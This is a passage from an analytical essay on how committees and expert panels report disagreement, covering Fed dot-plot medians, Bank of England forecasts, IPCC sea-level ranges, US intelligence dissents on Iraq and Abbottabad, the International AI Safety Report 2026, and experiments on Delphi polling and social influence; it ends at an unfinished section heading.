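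Until September 2015, the Federal Reserve's official table of projections gave only the central tendency and the range, and analysts worked out the median interest rate by counting dots on the dot plot. The Fed then added medians for interest rates and the other variables, which saved analysts the counting but also gave journalists an official number to use in headlines.

Fed chairs have tried to play down the dots almost from the start, while continuing to publish them. In March 2014, after the dots had moved up, Janet Yellen told reporters not to treat them as the committee's main way of speaking to the public. Jerome Powell warned in 2019 that people who concentrate on a few dots can miss the larger picture.

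### June 2025: one participant from a different headline

In June 2025 the FOMC's target range for the federal funds rate was 4.25% to 4.50%. The dots mark the midpoint of the range, so a dot at 4.375% meant no cut that year, and each quarter point below that meant one cut. The dot plots from March and June show the following counts.

| Cuts in 2025 | Rate at end of 2025 | Participants in March | Participants in June |
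|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.375% | 4 | 7 |
| One | 4.125% | 4 | 2 |
| Two | 3.875% | 9 | 8 |
| Three | 3.625% | 2 | 2 |

The median of 19 answers is the tenth lowest. In June, two participants wanted three cuts and eight wanted two. Those were the ten lowest rates, so the median was 3.875%. The Fed published this as 3.9%, and the headline was two cuts. If one of those ten had chosen one cut instead, the median would have been 4.125% and the headline would have been one cut. If three of the twelve who wanted any cuts had chosen none, the headline would have been no cuts.

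The summary figures also did not show a change of opinion. Between March and June, the number of people who wanted no cuts grew from four to seven, which readers could see only by counting the dots. The Fed's table has the same median for the end of 2025 in both months (3.9%), the same central tendency (3.9% to 4.4%) and the same range (3.6% to 4.4%).

The FOMC ended up cutting rates three times, as only two participants had recommended in June. The other seventeen had said what they thought appropriate given the evidence in June and were free to change their minds, so the outcome doesn't make them bad forecasters. But it shows that someone who uses the median to forecast the committee's decisions can easily be wrong.

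Dots can also reveal opposition that the vote leaves out. At the last meeting of 2025, two voters dissented because they wanted no cut, but Advisor Perspectives' *The Fed's Silent Dissenters* (2025) points out that six participants submitted a year-end rate that implied no cut at that meeting. With only weeks of the year left, submitting such a dot was almost equivalent to voting against the cut, which means nearly a third of participants opposed it by this measure.

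### June 2026: a median that nobody projected

Warsh held his first meeting as chair in June 2026. He encouraged his colleagues to submit projections but gave none himself, so there were 18 dots. The target range was 3.50% to 3.75%, with a midpoint of 3.625%. Basis Point Insight's *Fed Holds Rates, but Warsh Debut Delivers Hawkish Reset* (2026) gives the counts for the end of 2026:

| Change by the end of 2026 | Rate | Participants |
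|---|---|---|
| Three quarter-point rises | 4.375% | 1 |
| Two rises | 4.125% | 5 |
| One rise | 3.875% | 3 |
| No change | 3.625% | 8 |
| One cut | 3.375% | 1 |

Nine participants projected rates above the current range and nine projected rates within or below it. The ninth-lowest projection was 3.625% and the tenth-lowest was 3.875%, so the median was their midpoint, 3.75%, which the Fed printed as 3.8%. No participant had projected 3.75%, and the FOMC could not reach it with an ordinary quarter-point move because it is the boundary between the existing range and the next one up. The Fed's rounding confirms the calculation, since a median of 3.875% would have appeared as 3.9%, as it did a year earlier.

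Many readers took the number for a forecast of one rise. Business Standard's *Fed begins Warsh era by keeping rates on hold* (2026) reported that officials' projections showed the rate rising a quarter of a point by the end of the year. But only three of the 18 participants had recommended that. As the Reuters reporter Ann Saphir noted, six of the nine who wanted higher rates thought more than one rise would be needed. Continuum Economics' *Policy may prove less hawkish than the dots, assuming slowing in data* (2026) was more careful, putting the true median at 3.75% and describing a rise as a close call.

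The same goes for the path over several years. The medians were 3.8% for 2026, 3.6% for 2027 and 3.4% for 2028, which looks like a rise followed by gradual cuts. No participant can have projected that path, because nobody projected 3.8% for 2026. The later medians had little support either. According to Continuum Economics, only two people were at the median for 2027, with eight above and eight below.

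The 18 dots were split evenly, so, as with the earlier ten-member panel, a single member could determine the median. Here that member was Warsh, the chair, who had declined to answer. If he had answered 3.625% or lower, the median would have been 3.625%, and the headline would have been that the Fed expected no change. If he had answered 3.875% or higher, the median would have been 3.875%, a full quarter-point rise. The mean of the 18 dots was 3.83%, and adding his answer at either 3.625% or 3.875% would have moved it by less than 0.02 percentage points.

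Participants also disagreed less than the dots suggested. All 12 voters chose to leave rates unchanged that day. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026), released three weeks later, record that most participants discussed scenarios in which inflation would soon start to return to the Fed's 2% goal, and almost all of them thought the FOMC should then hold rates or eventually lower them. Most participants also discussed scenarios in which inflation would stay high, and almost all of them thought some increase would then be warranted. So they broadly agreed on how to respond to either outcome but differed over which was more likely, though probably not by much, given Warsh's remark that he "didn't hear tons of conviction".

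That would have been far more useful than 3.8% to a bank or a homebuyer making plans. They would have known to watch for a fall in inflation, and known what the FOMC would probably do with or without one.

### September 2026 and the review of the dots

By September, participants mostly agreed about 2026. The FOMC voted unanimously to raise the range to between 3.75% and 4.00%. The Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026) gives the median projection for the end of 2026 as 4.1%, which implied one more rise. Warsh again gave no projection. Of the other 18 participants, 16 projected a further rise that year and two projected no change, according to The Standard's *Fed policymakers forecast one more rate hike this year* (2026).

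The September median was a fair summary of the direction. Seven of the 16 would have had to switch to "no change" to move it, compared with one person in June, and no submission from Warsh could have changed it. Yet both medians appeared in the same row of the same table with the same precision, so a reader who saw only that row could not tell that September's was much more robust than June's.

The median also did not indicate the timing. In October the FOMC kept rates unchanged, and two members dissented in favor of a rise, according to Schwab Asset Management's *Divided Fed Chooses Patience, Leaves Rates Unchanged*. The committee published no new projections at that meeting, and the next set was due in December.

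Warsh may yet change or abolish the dots. In June he set up five task forces and said he expected the one on communications to propose changes to the projections. He hoped most of the groups would finish by the end of the year. Their members range from academics to chief executives (Halaschak, 2026, *Academics and CEOs dominate Fed advisory boards*). In October he announced that from 2027 some meetings would deal only with strategy, leaving six that set interest rates in 2028.

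Warsh has two objections to publishing forecasts of this kind. The first, set out in Hindustan Times' *Kevin Warsh Wants the Fed to Stop Explaining Everything*, is that markets fixate on the forecasts and the committee then feels bound by them. The second is that market prices are one of the Fed's best sources of information about the economy, and they lose their value if traders are only repeating what the Fed told them. Both objections would apply as much to a perfectly reported set of individual views as to the median. They would apply less to scenarios, which show traders how the Fed would respond to events without indicating which events to expect.

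### The case for the median

The median has a stronger justification on a committee that votes on a single number than on most forecasting panels. Suppose each member has a preferred interest rate and likes other rates less the further they are from it. The median member's preferred rate will then beat any alternative in a straight majority vote. If the alternative is higher, for example, the median member and everyone who prefers a lower rate will vote against it. Economists call this the median voter theorem. If the dots are recommendations, their median is a natural first guess at what the committee would decide today.

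The guess is weaker than it looks for the Fed, because the Fed's median includes participants who don't vote. Continuum Economics thought the voters in June 2026 were less inclined to raise rates than the group as a whole. The theorem also concerns a vote taken now, and FOMC members will have seen six more months of data when they vote in December. The argument still has merit, but it doesn't apply to a panel forecasting when a technology will arrive, because that outcome doesn't depend on a vote.

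The other argument for the median is that it gives the public a simple summary. The June 2026 projections covered 19 combinations of variable and period, so 18 participants produced nearly 340 numbers. Few people outside the financial industry will study these, and most of those who try will want a summary. Alan Blinder, a former Fed vice chair, has warned that a central bank speaking with a cacophony of voices may end up with no voice at all. A household deciding whether to fix its mortgage rate may find a rough central number more useful than 18 opinions, provided that the opinions cluster near it.

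Research suggests that markets get information from the dots. Brent Bundick and Trenton Herriford of the Kansas City Fed reported in 2017 that publishing the interest-rate projections had reduced uncertainty about future policy. Sebastian Hillenbrand, a finance researcher, has found that long-term bond yields respond to changes in the Fed's longer-run projections. The first result comes mostly from years when rates were near zero and the Fed was giving plenty of other guidance, so it is hard to know how much of the reduction the dots caused. Neither finding shows that the median gives traders any information beyond the individual dots.

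The market reaction in June 2026 doesn't settle that question either. Business Standard reported that Treasury yields rose after the announcement and futures prices shifted towards a rate rise by September. Investors may have misread the 3.8%, but they could equally have been responding sensibly to the individual dots, because in March every participant had expected to cut rates or hold them, as the investment firm PIMCO noted. The FOMC had also dropped language in its statement that pointed towards cuts. Because all this news came out at once, the reaction to the median can't be separated from the reaction to the rest.

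### The Bank of England: from one forecast to nine statements

The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee has nine members and publishes how each of them voted, but for most of its history it issued one collective forecast. The Bank presented this forecast as a fan chart, a format it introduced for inflation in February 1996, the year before the committee was created. The chart's colored bands widen as the forecast extends further into the future. In the later standard version, the darkest band covers the middle 30% of outcomes and the whole fan covers 90%.

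A fan chart therefore shows uncertainty but not disagreement, while the dots show disagreement but not uncertainty. The fan chart's distribution has a single peak, so it cannot show two groups of members whose forecasts are far apart. The committee had to agree on one set of bands as its "best collective judgement", and a member who rejected them had to say so in a speech or rely on a sentence in the minutes.

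After UK inflation passed 11% in 2022, the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, the former Fed chair, to review its forecasting. In his April 2024 report, he recommended dropping the fan charts. He found that they had weak conceptual foundations, conveyed little that the Bank couldn't say more directly, and got little public attention. He wanted the Bank to put less emphasis on its central forecast and to publish alternative scenarios showing how policy might respond if the economy took a different course. He did not recommend that members publish their own interest-rate forecasts, like the Fed's dots, and left that decision to the Bank.

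The Bank promised to act on all twelve of his recommendations. In November 2024 its report set out three cases for how persistent inflation might be. In the mildest, inflationary pressure would fade as the global shocks behind it passed. In the second, reducing it would take a period of weak demand. In the third, lasting changes in how firms set prices and wages would keep it high. The central forecast used the second case, but members could say which case they found most convincing, so they could disagree about the economy without having to negotiate over the shape of a curve.

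In November 2025 the minutes began to include a short statement from each named member. The committee voted 5–4 to keep its rate at 4%. The governor, Andrew Bailey, voted with the majority but wrote that he wanted to see whether the fall in inflation would last. In December he voted for a cut, and the committee lowered the rate to 3.75%, again by 5–4. Anyone who had read the November statements knew whose vote to watch and what evidence might change it. The Fed's June 2026 dots were just as evenly split, but they did not show who was near the middle or what evidence those officials were waiting for.

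Publishing names alongside views has a drawback, because people speak differently when they know that outsiders will read their words. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat studied FOMC meetings before and after 1993, when members learned that the Fed had kept transcripts and would publish them. In a 2018 paper, they found that less experienced members then came better prepared and brought more data, but were also more reluctant to challenge the prevailing view. They judged that the better preparation mattered more on balance. The Bank's signed paragraphs, written after the vote, are less intrusive than transcripts because members can still argue freely in the room, so they probably keep most of the benefit and do less harm.

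### Bernanke's proposal for the Fed

Bernanke made a related proposal for the Fed in a May 2025 paper, *Improving Fed Communications*. He argued that the existing projections concentrate on the most likely path and give little information about risks or how the FOMC would respond to a surprise. He proposed a quarterly Economic Review built around a forecast by Fed staff, with alternative scenarios and what each might mean for interest rates.

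If the FOMC used its staff's forecast, participants would not have to agree on a common forecast of their own, a problem the Bank of England spent years negotiating over. Unlike a set of separate medians, the staff's forecast would also be internally consistent, because its figures for growth, inflation and interest rates would come from one analysis. Participants who disagreed could explain where they departed from it, which would be easier to follow than 19 forecasts with no common starting point.

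A review of this kind could have published the two scenarios from the June 2026 minutes on the day of the meeting, with the response that participants favored in each. But scenarios usually come without probabilities, so readers would have learned what the Fed would do if inflation stayed high, but not how likely its policymakers thought that was, which was what they disagreed about. Asking each participant to put a probability on each scenario would have shown whether the nine who projected a rise were nearly certain that inflation would persist or only thought it more likely than not.

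## How scientific assessments and intelligence estimates report dissent

Scientific assessments and intelligence estimates are joint texts, so everyone who signs one has to accept the same wording, whereas Fed officials can publish 18 different interest rates on one chart without agreeing on any of them. When the authors can't agree on a number, they can leave it out, describe the problem in a caveat, or let the dissenters write their own paragraph. Most decision-makers read only the summary, so a dissent printed elsewhere may never reach them.

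### Sea level in the IPCC's 2007 report

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is a United Nations body whose volunteer scientists review climate research every few years. Each review runs to many hundreds of pages, and governments approve its short summary for policymakers line by line.

In 2001 the IPCC considered it very unlikely that ice sheets would respond rapidly enough to speed up sea-level rise during the 21st century. That view became harder to defend after early 2002, when a large part of the Larsen B ice shelf in Antarctica broke up within weeks and the glaciers behind it began flowing faster into the sea. The next report, IPCC (2007), acknowledged that such changes had reopened the question and that existing models left out some of the processes responsible.

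*Summary for Policymakers* (Alley, Berntsen and colleagues, 2007) has a table of projected sea-level rise by the 2090s. The figures run from 18 cm, the bottom of the range for the lowest-emissions scenario, to 59 cm, the top of the range for the highest. The column is headed "model-based range excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow".

The table did include some ice flow. The IPCC (2007) chapter behind it assumed that the recent speed-up would continue at its 1993–2003 rate, which adds about 3.5 cm over 110 years. The chapter also considered two alternatives. If the speed-up was temporary and faded, the sea would rise about 2 cm less. If ice flow increased in step with global temperature, the top of each range would be 10 to 20 cm higher. In the highest-emissions scenario, this would add up to 17 cm, raising the top figure from 59 cm to roughly 76 cm. The chapter stated that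 the likelihood of the three assumptions could not be judged, but the table included only the first.

The summary mentions the extra 10 to 20 cm in the text below the table and adds that larger values can't be excluded. Three pages later it says of the missing ice processes that there is "no consensus on their magnitude". The disagreement therefore reached the summary that ministers and officials read, but only in the text, not in the table.

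Many readers compared the table with the 2001 report, whose top figure was 88 cm. RealClimate (2007), a blog run by climate scientists, complained that newspapers were reporting a cut from 88 cm to 59 cm. The two figures were not comparable, because the 2001 projections ran to 2100 and handled uncertainty differently. The IPCC thought the older ranges would have been similar if the 2001 report had used the newer method. But the headline maximum fell by a third just as scientists were becoming less sure how fast the ice could disappear.

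### The dispute over consensus

Michael Oppenheimer, a climate scientist at Princeton, and three co-authors criticized the summary that September in *The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill et al., 2007). They argued that seeking consensus draws attention to expected outcomes, and that policymakers then fix on the published numbers. Governments already accepted the basic science, they wrote, and now needed to know about the extreme possibilities that a consensus might leave out. The West Antarctic ice sheet alone holds enough ice to raise sea level by about 5 m.

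Oppenheimer and his co-authors cited ozone depletion as a precedent, in a passage that Grist reprinted. From 1974 onward, scientists projected the loss of the ozone layer with models that left out certain chemical reactions. Some researchers worried about the omission, but assessments played it down until 1985, when other scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica, which the missing reactions turned out to explain. For ice sheets, Oppenheimer and his co-authors said, the IPCC could have supplemented its models by asking experts for their own estimates.

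Susan Solomon, who had co-chaired the IPCC group responsible for the summary, and colleagues replied in *Science* that the article was misleading. According to India Environment Portal's *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), they objected to the claim that a premature drive for consensus had led the group to understate the risk, and pointed to the caveats in the summary's text. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2008) answered in *Response* that readers notice numbers and often ignore caveats, and that people were already quoting 59 cm as the maximum without qualification.

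The newspaper reports support Oppenheimer on that point, but the evidence is weaker for his claim that the drive for consensus was to blame. *The rapid disintegration of projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012), a later study based on interviews with people involved in the report, traced the missing West Antarctic figure partly to new data and partly to how the IPCC had selected and organized its writing teams. None of the interviewees mentioned pressure to reach a consensus. Other teams on the same assessment had published wide ranges when they disagreed. For example, those writing about climate sensitivity, the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, showed the full spread of estimates.

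So the IPCC's rules allowed the sea-level authors to print a range of competing estimates. The climate scientist Judith Curry, who discusses the study in *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (2012), thought they should have included every plausible scenario and, if possible, roughly how likely each was. She also thought the 2001 authors had been overconfident, and that their successors should have explained openly why they were less certain.

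### Asking the ice-sheet experts directly

In 2018 Jonathan Bamber, a glaciologist at the University of Bristol, and colleagues including Oppenheimer held the kind of exercise that the 2007 critics had wanted. They brought together 22 experts in two workshops, one in the United States and one in Britain. Each expert gave ranges for snowfall, melting and ice flow on the Greenland, West Antarctic and East Antarctic ice sheets. The organizers also asked how much a very bad outcome in one place would raise the chance of one elsewhere.

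The experts first answered test questions from their own field whose answers the organizers could check. Those who gave accurate and informative ranges received more weight in the final forecast. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, published these results for the ice sheets' contribution by 2100:

| Warming by 2100 | Median | 17th to 83rd percentile | 5th to 95th percentile |
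|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 26 cm | 12 to 53 cm | 3 to 81 cm |
| 5°C | 51 cm | 22 to 112 cm | 7 to 178 cm |

The IPCC's 2013 report had put the ice sheets' contribution at 6 to 35 cm, with a median of 19 cm, for a comparable high-emissions scenario. The new median was well above that range.

In the 5°C case, the 95th percentile is 25 times the 5th. Both percentiles come from a single merged distribution, so readers can't tell from them whether the experts split into camps or all gave very wide ranges.

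Medians also don't show which ice sheets could contribute heavily in the worst outcomes. Greenland supplies about half of the mean contribution in the 5°C case, but in the worst tenth of outcomes West Antarctica supplies about half and Greenland less than a third. For 2200, the median contribution from East Antarctica is 6 cm, while the mean is 48 cm and the 95th percentile is almost 4 m. A coastal planner who saw only the medians would have little reason to fund research on East Antarctica.

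### The 2021 report's separate line

By 2021 the IPCC had put a number on the outcome that its 2007 table left out. That year's *Summary for Policymakers*, by Allan, Arias and colleagues, gives a likely sea-level rise by 2100 of 0.63 to 1.01 m above the 1995–2014 average under very high emissions. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and the authors had medium confidence in the range. They added, with low confidence in the figures, that they could not rule out a rise approaching 2 m by 2100 and 5 m by 2150, because of deep uncertainty about how ice sheets behave.

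The summary's sea-level chart shows the high outcome as a dashed line above the shaded likely range. This is much better than the 2007 treatment, because someone who looks only at the chart can still see that the sea might rise far more than a meter. The line marks the 83rd percentile of projections that include the poorly understood ice processes. About a sixth of those projections are higher, so the line is not a worst case.

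The authors gave no probability for the dashed line, and readers can easily infer the wrong one from their wording. They describe ice-sheet collapse as a "low-likelihood" outcome, meaning that they think it improbable, and the 2 m figure as "low confidence", meaning that the evidence behind it is weak. An outcome can still be fairly probable when the evidence for it is weak. A port authority deciding how high to build a sea wall needs to know whether the chance is nearer 1% or 10%, and it can't work that out from either phrase. It also can't tell whether most specialists consider a 2 m rise a remote possibility or a few think it quite likely.

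Bamber's panel did provide estimates, which put the 95th percentile of total sea-level rise above 2 m with 5°C of warming, once the expansion of warmer seawater and the melting of glaciers are added. This implies at least a one-in-twenty chance of exceeding 2 m. The figure rests on the judgment of 22 people about something nobody has observed, so the IPCC had grounds for not printing a probability. But the port authority still has to choose a height for its wall, and without a published probability it must rely on its own guess, which is probably worse than the experts'.

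### Iraq: dissent inside the key judgments

US intelligence agencies set out their joint view of a major question in a National Intelligence Estimate, which opens with a few pages of key judgments. An agency that rejects a judgment can record its dissent under its own name, stating which claim it disputes and why. These dissents used to be footnotes, and officials still speak of an agency "taking a footnote", but many now appear in the main text or in a box headed "alternative view". However, only agencies can dissent in this way, so the estimate does not record the view of an analyst whose own agency overrules her.

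In October 2002 the agencies completed *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*, which senators had requested before voting on whether to authorize war. According to its key judgments, Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and, if left unchecked, would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. Most agencies judged with moderate confidence that Iraq was likely to have one by 2007 to 2009.

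The nuclear case relied heavily on high-strength aluminum tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. Most agencies believed the tubes were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The Energy Department, whose laboratories employed many of the government's centrifuge specialists, thought the tubes probably had another purpose, but it agreed, based on other evidence, that Iraq was restarting its nuclear program. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research accepted Energy's technical judgment and thought the tubes were most likely for artillery rockets. It also found the evidence for a restarted program inadequate and declined to predict when Iraq might have a weapon.

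Counting only the votes on the conclusion made the majority's case look stronger than it was. State was the only agency to dissent from the judgment that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, but two agencies, including the one with the deepest technical knowledge, dissented on the tubes, which State considered central to the argument.

Both dissents were in the key judgments. Energy's was one sentence in parentheses directly after the claim about the tubes. State's was longer and came at the end, with a pointer to it in the opening paragraph. A third disagreement was much harder to find. State called the reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa "highly dubious", but did so in an annex some 60 pages after the passage that described those reports. In January 2003 President George W. Bush repeated the Africa claim in his State of the Union address, attributing it to the British government.

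The public saw less of the disagreement. In an unclassified paper released that October, the CIA wrote that most specialists thought the tubes were for enriching uranium while some thought they were for conventional weapons. It did not say that the "some" included the Energy Department.

After the invasion, US inspectors found that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and had not restarted it. The State Department had been closer to the truth than the majority, although it shared the other agencies' mistaken judgment that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The summary included the department's dissent, with its name and reasons, but Congress still authorized the war within two weeks. Some members would probably have voted the same way whatever the estimate said. But neither side had given a probability, so even a careful reader could not tell whether the department thought a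 restarted program was almost as likely as not or only a remote possibility.

### Abbottabad: probabilities without a summary

By March 2011 the CIA had found a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where it suspected that Osama bin Laden was living, though the evidence also fitted other occupants, such as a drug dealer or a wealthy recluse. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, draw on published accounts of a meeting that month at which President Barack Obama's advisers gave him their estimates. The leader of the CIA team put the chance that bin Laden was there as high as 95%, while Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, put it at 60%. Most people were at about 80%, and a few were as low as 40% or 30%.

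Obama, who had to make the decision, received a full report of the disagreement directly but found it confusing. He later complained that he was getting "probabilities that disguised uncertainty", and he told his advisers that the odds were about 50/50.

Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist, and Richard Zeckhauser, an economist, argue that Obama should have averaged the estimates. They imagine two urns, one with 40% red marbles and the other with 80%. You win a prize for drawing a red marble, but you don't know which urn is which. You are equally likely to pick either, so your chance of winning is 60%. An adviser who thinks 40% and 80% are equally credible estimates should therefore tell the president 60%. If one estimate is more credible, it should get more weight, but the result is still a single number. They conclude that for someone choosing between actions, a range of probabilities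 always implies a point estimate, even if nobody states it.

By this reasoning, 50% was too low. The president would have had to give two-thirds of the weight to a group at 35% and one-third to a group at 80% to reach that figure, although most people in the room gave estimates near 80%. Friedman told the US broadcaster NPR in 2014 that Obama had in effect given the most weight to the lowest and least credible estimates. People often lean toward pessimistic estimates when the odds are unclear. In experiments, they will pay to bet on an urn with a known mix of marbles instead of one with an unknown mix, even when they have no reason to expect worse odds from the unknown mix.

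Averaging discards the spread of opinion. In place of the spread, Friedman and Zeckhauser would report how far the estimate might move if more evidence came in. Suppose the average is 60%, and another month of surveillance would probably move it to either 90% or 30%. Waiting could then be worth the risk that bin Laden leaves or learns of the plan. If another month would barely change the figure, the president may as well decide now. The president can't tell from the spread whether to wait, because advisers can disagree widely even when the evidence won't improve.

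*The Point Of Probabilities*, on the economist John Kay's website, disputes that Obama meant 50/50 as an estimate. On this reading, he was saying that he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there. That may well be what he meant, but he still needed some sense of the odds, since he would presumably not have sent troops into Pakistan on a 2% chance. The objection does suggest that the gap between 50% and 70% mattered less than Friedman and Zeckhauser imply, because if the raid was worth attempting at even odds, a better average of the estimates would not have changed his decision.

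An average would also have hidden a reason for doubt that Obama could use. Morell has said that the Iraq failure made him cautious, which is a reason to doubt the agency's judgment in general but has little to do with the compound itself. If Obama had heard only "about 70%", he would not have known to ask whether the CIA had fixed what went wrong in 2002. The best briefing would probably have given him the average first, then the main reason for each of the extreme estimates.

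Bin Laden was in the compound, though one outcome can't show whether the team leader's 95% was better calibrated than Morell's 60%.

### The International AI Safety Report 2026

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing governments have to the IPCC-style assessment they wanted for AI. Its second full edition was published in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed. Over 30 countries and international organizations nominated members to an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but the writers have the final say over the content. IPCC summaries, by contrast, need every government's assent. Not needing that assent makes it easier for the report's writers to describe a dispute openly.

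The 2026 edition describes three plausible paths for AI progress between now and 2030 instead of giving a date for advanced AI. Progress could slow or level off, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically. The edition also explains what might lead to each path. For example, shortages of data or energy could slow progress, and AI systems that speed up AI research could accelerate it. A government can watch for those developments, which makes the paths more useful than a median year with no explanation.

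The report marks disagreement with phrases such as "some experts" and "others". On jobs, for example, it says some economists expect new work to replace what AI takes over, while others expect large falls in employment and wages. Such disagreements appear in its summary as well as its chapters, so decision-makers see that experts are divided. But the report has no equivalent of the State Department's signed dissent, and it stresses that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor.

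A reader therefore can't find out how many of the contributors expect dramatic acceleration, or what probability they give it. The wording would fit whether 5 of 100 contributors expected it or 45, though a finance ministry might reasonably treat it as a remote contingency in the first case and should make it part of the main plan in the second. The three paths also cover nearly everything that could happen, so no outcome in 2030 could show that the authors were wrong. The contributors could fix much of this by each anonymously dividing 100% among the paths. They would not need to agree on a sentence, and the report could publish all the answers beside the text.

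### The case for filtering dissent

The most obvious drawback of publishing every disagreement is that people with an interest in the outcome can exploit it. Several commenters on Curry's post about the West Antarctic study treated a dispute over one ice sheet as a reason to reject climate projections altogether. One claimed there was no evidence that carbon dioxide warms the atmosphere. These comments show how easily someone can stretch a narrow disagreement into a broad one, though a few blog comments can't show how the wider public would react.

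Dissenters may have interests too. In September 1961, a US estimate put the number of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers at 10 to 25. Air Force intelligence dissented, estimating about 50. The true number was below 10. The Air Force was seeking money for its own missiles, and a signed dissent gave it an official document to cite. But because the dissent was signed, readers could take that interest into account, which they could not have done if it had been attributed to "some analysts".

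Another drawback is that a weak view can gain equal standing with a strong one. The sentence "some experts believe X, while others believe Y" gives each side half the space, whether the panel is split 50–50 or 99–1. Leaving out the weaker view solves this only if the authors can tell which view is weaker, and in 2002 a majority of US agencies could not. Publishing the number of experts on each side corrects the impression of equality without requiring that judgment. Bamber's test questions go further by giving more weight to experts who have shown that they know how uncertain they are. The questions can't establish who is right about 2100, and an expert who does well on questions with known answers may do badly at forecasting a collapse that nobody has ever seen.

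## Experiments on polling, combining and reading divided forecasts

Experimenters can put one question to several groups under different rules and compare the answers with the truth. A central bank can't test its methods this way because it can't hold the same meeting twice. But most experimental subjects have been students guessing facts or volunteers forecasting events a few months away, and neither group is much like a panel of specialists looking decades ahead.

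### Polling in anonymous rounds

The best-known procedure for questioning a panel is the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed in the 1950s. Each member answers privately, then a facilitator sends everyone a summary, usually the median and quartiles, and asks them to answer again. In the classic version, members outside the quartiles also give anonymous reasons for their answers. The rounds continue until the answers stop changing much, and the mean or median of the last round becomes the panel's forecast. Because members don't know who gave which answer, senior members find it harder to dominate and people can change their minds without embarrassment.

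Delphi's record in trials is good but not spectacular. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), a review by the psychologists Gene Rowe and George Wright, compared it with averaging the answers of people who never interacted. Delphi did better in 12 studies and worse in two, with two ties. Compared with ordinary meetings, it did better in five studies and worse in one, with two ties.

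The 12 wins are weaker evidence than they appear. According to Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, only five of those studies reported significant gains in accuracy over the rounds, and two of the five may have analyzed the same data. The other seven gave qualified support. In one, later rounds improved forecasts of when an event would happen but not of whether it would. In another, panels of computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate on questions from their own field and less accurate on others.

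The feedback a facilitator sends to panelists seems to matter a great deal. In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright asked some people to answer again without new information, showed others the group's mean and median, and showed a third group the other members' reasons without any averages. The people who read reasons changed their forecasts least, but the changes they made tended to bring them closer to the truth. The others made larger changes that did not tend to improve accuracy. This makes sense, because a panelist can see from an average how far she is from her colleagues but not which of them has made a mistake.

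Members' answers generally converge over the rounds, which an organizer can easily mistake for progress. Rowe and Wright think three rounds are usually enough, and they warn against continuing in the hope of forcing a consensus if members have fundamental reasons for their different forecasts. Members also tend to drop out after each round, and if the dissenters leave first, the spread will shrink without anyone having changed their mind. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) advises organizers to fix the stopping rule in advance and report how many people dropped out. It also holds that a Delphi study supports a claim about expert consensus and "nothing stronger", which is a sensible rule for any forecast that nobody can yet check.

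### Does it help to see other people's answers?

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) is the most cited warning about convergence. The researchers recruited 144 students in Zurich, divided them into groups of 12, and asked six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. Each student sat alone at a computer, answered each question five times, and was paid for every answer close to the truth. Depending on the question, students saw either no information about the group's answers between rounds, the group's mean, or every member's earlier answers.

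Lorenz and colleagues found that when students could see others' answers, the spread within the group fell sharply, but the error of the group's average did not fall significantly. The truth also tended to lie closer to the edge of the group's answers. The researchers measured this with a score that is 6 when the truth lies between the two middle answers and 0 when it lies outside all 12. Seeing others' answers lowered the score by about one point, so an observer had to include about one more person on each side to capture the truth. The students also became more confident.

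In *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014) found a more favorable result with a similar task. Nearly 300 undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania answered 16 factual questions twice. About a third worked alone. The rest saw the first answers from their group of eight to ten and had 90 seconds to discuss them in an online chat before answering again. The students who worked alone did not improve on any question, while those who talked improved significantly on 75% of the questions. Their answers also drew closer together on more than 80% of the questions, but their confidence did not rise consistently.

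Gürçay and colleagues then reanalyzed the Zurich data using their own measure of accuracy and statistical tests, and found that social influence had helped there too. The two experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. The Zurich team asked whether the group's average improved, while the main tests in the Pennsylvania study compare the errors of individuals, who can improve without changing the average.

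The Pennsylvania team's own model assumes that each person moves part of the way towards the group's median, and that confident people move less. Nobody crosses the median, so it does not change in a group with an odd number of members. Yet the model predicted more accurate individual answers on 94% of the questions. Someone who has to give her own estimate should therefore look at what others have said, but an organizer who already plans to publish the median may gain much less from showing it to the panel first.

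Discussion probably added some knowledge as well. In the chats, groups whose members proposed more estimates, or changed the ones they had, ended with more accurate medians. But the comments explained only about 3% of the variation in accuracy, and 90 seconds is too short to settle a serious dispute.

Later work suggests that whether influence helps depends on the group. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect depended on the combination of people's initial answers and how far a few members dominated the exchange. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) similarly presents a mathematical model in which the group's initial diversity and accuracy determine whether influence helps.

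In the Zurich experiment, a few huge guesses made the mean far too high on most questions, while the typical student guessed too low. Showing students the mean therefore raised their guesses towards the truth by luck. On a question about the distant future, the organizer can see how diverse the first answers are but not how accurate, so can't tell in advance whether feedback will help.

### What a converged panel may have lost

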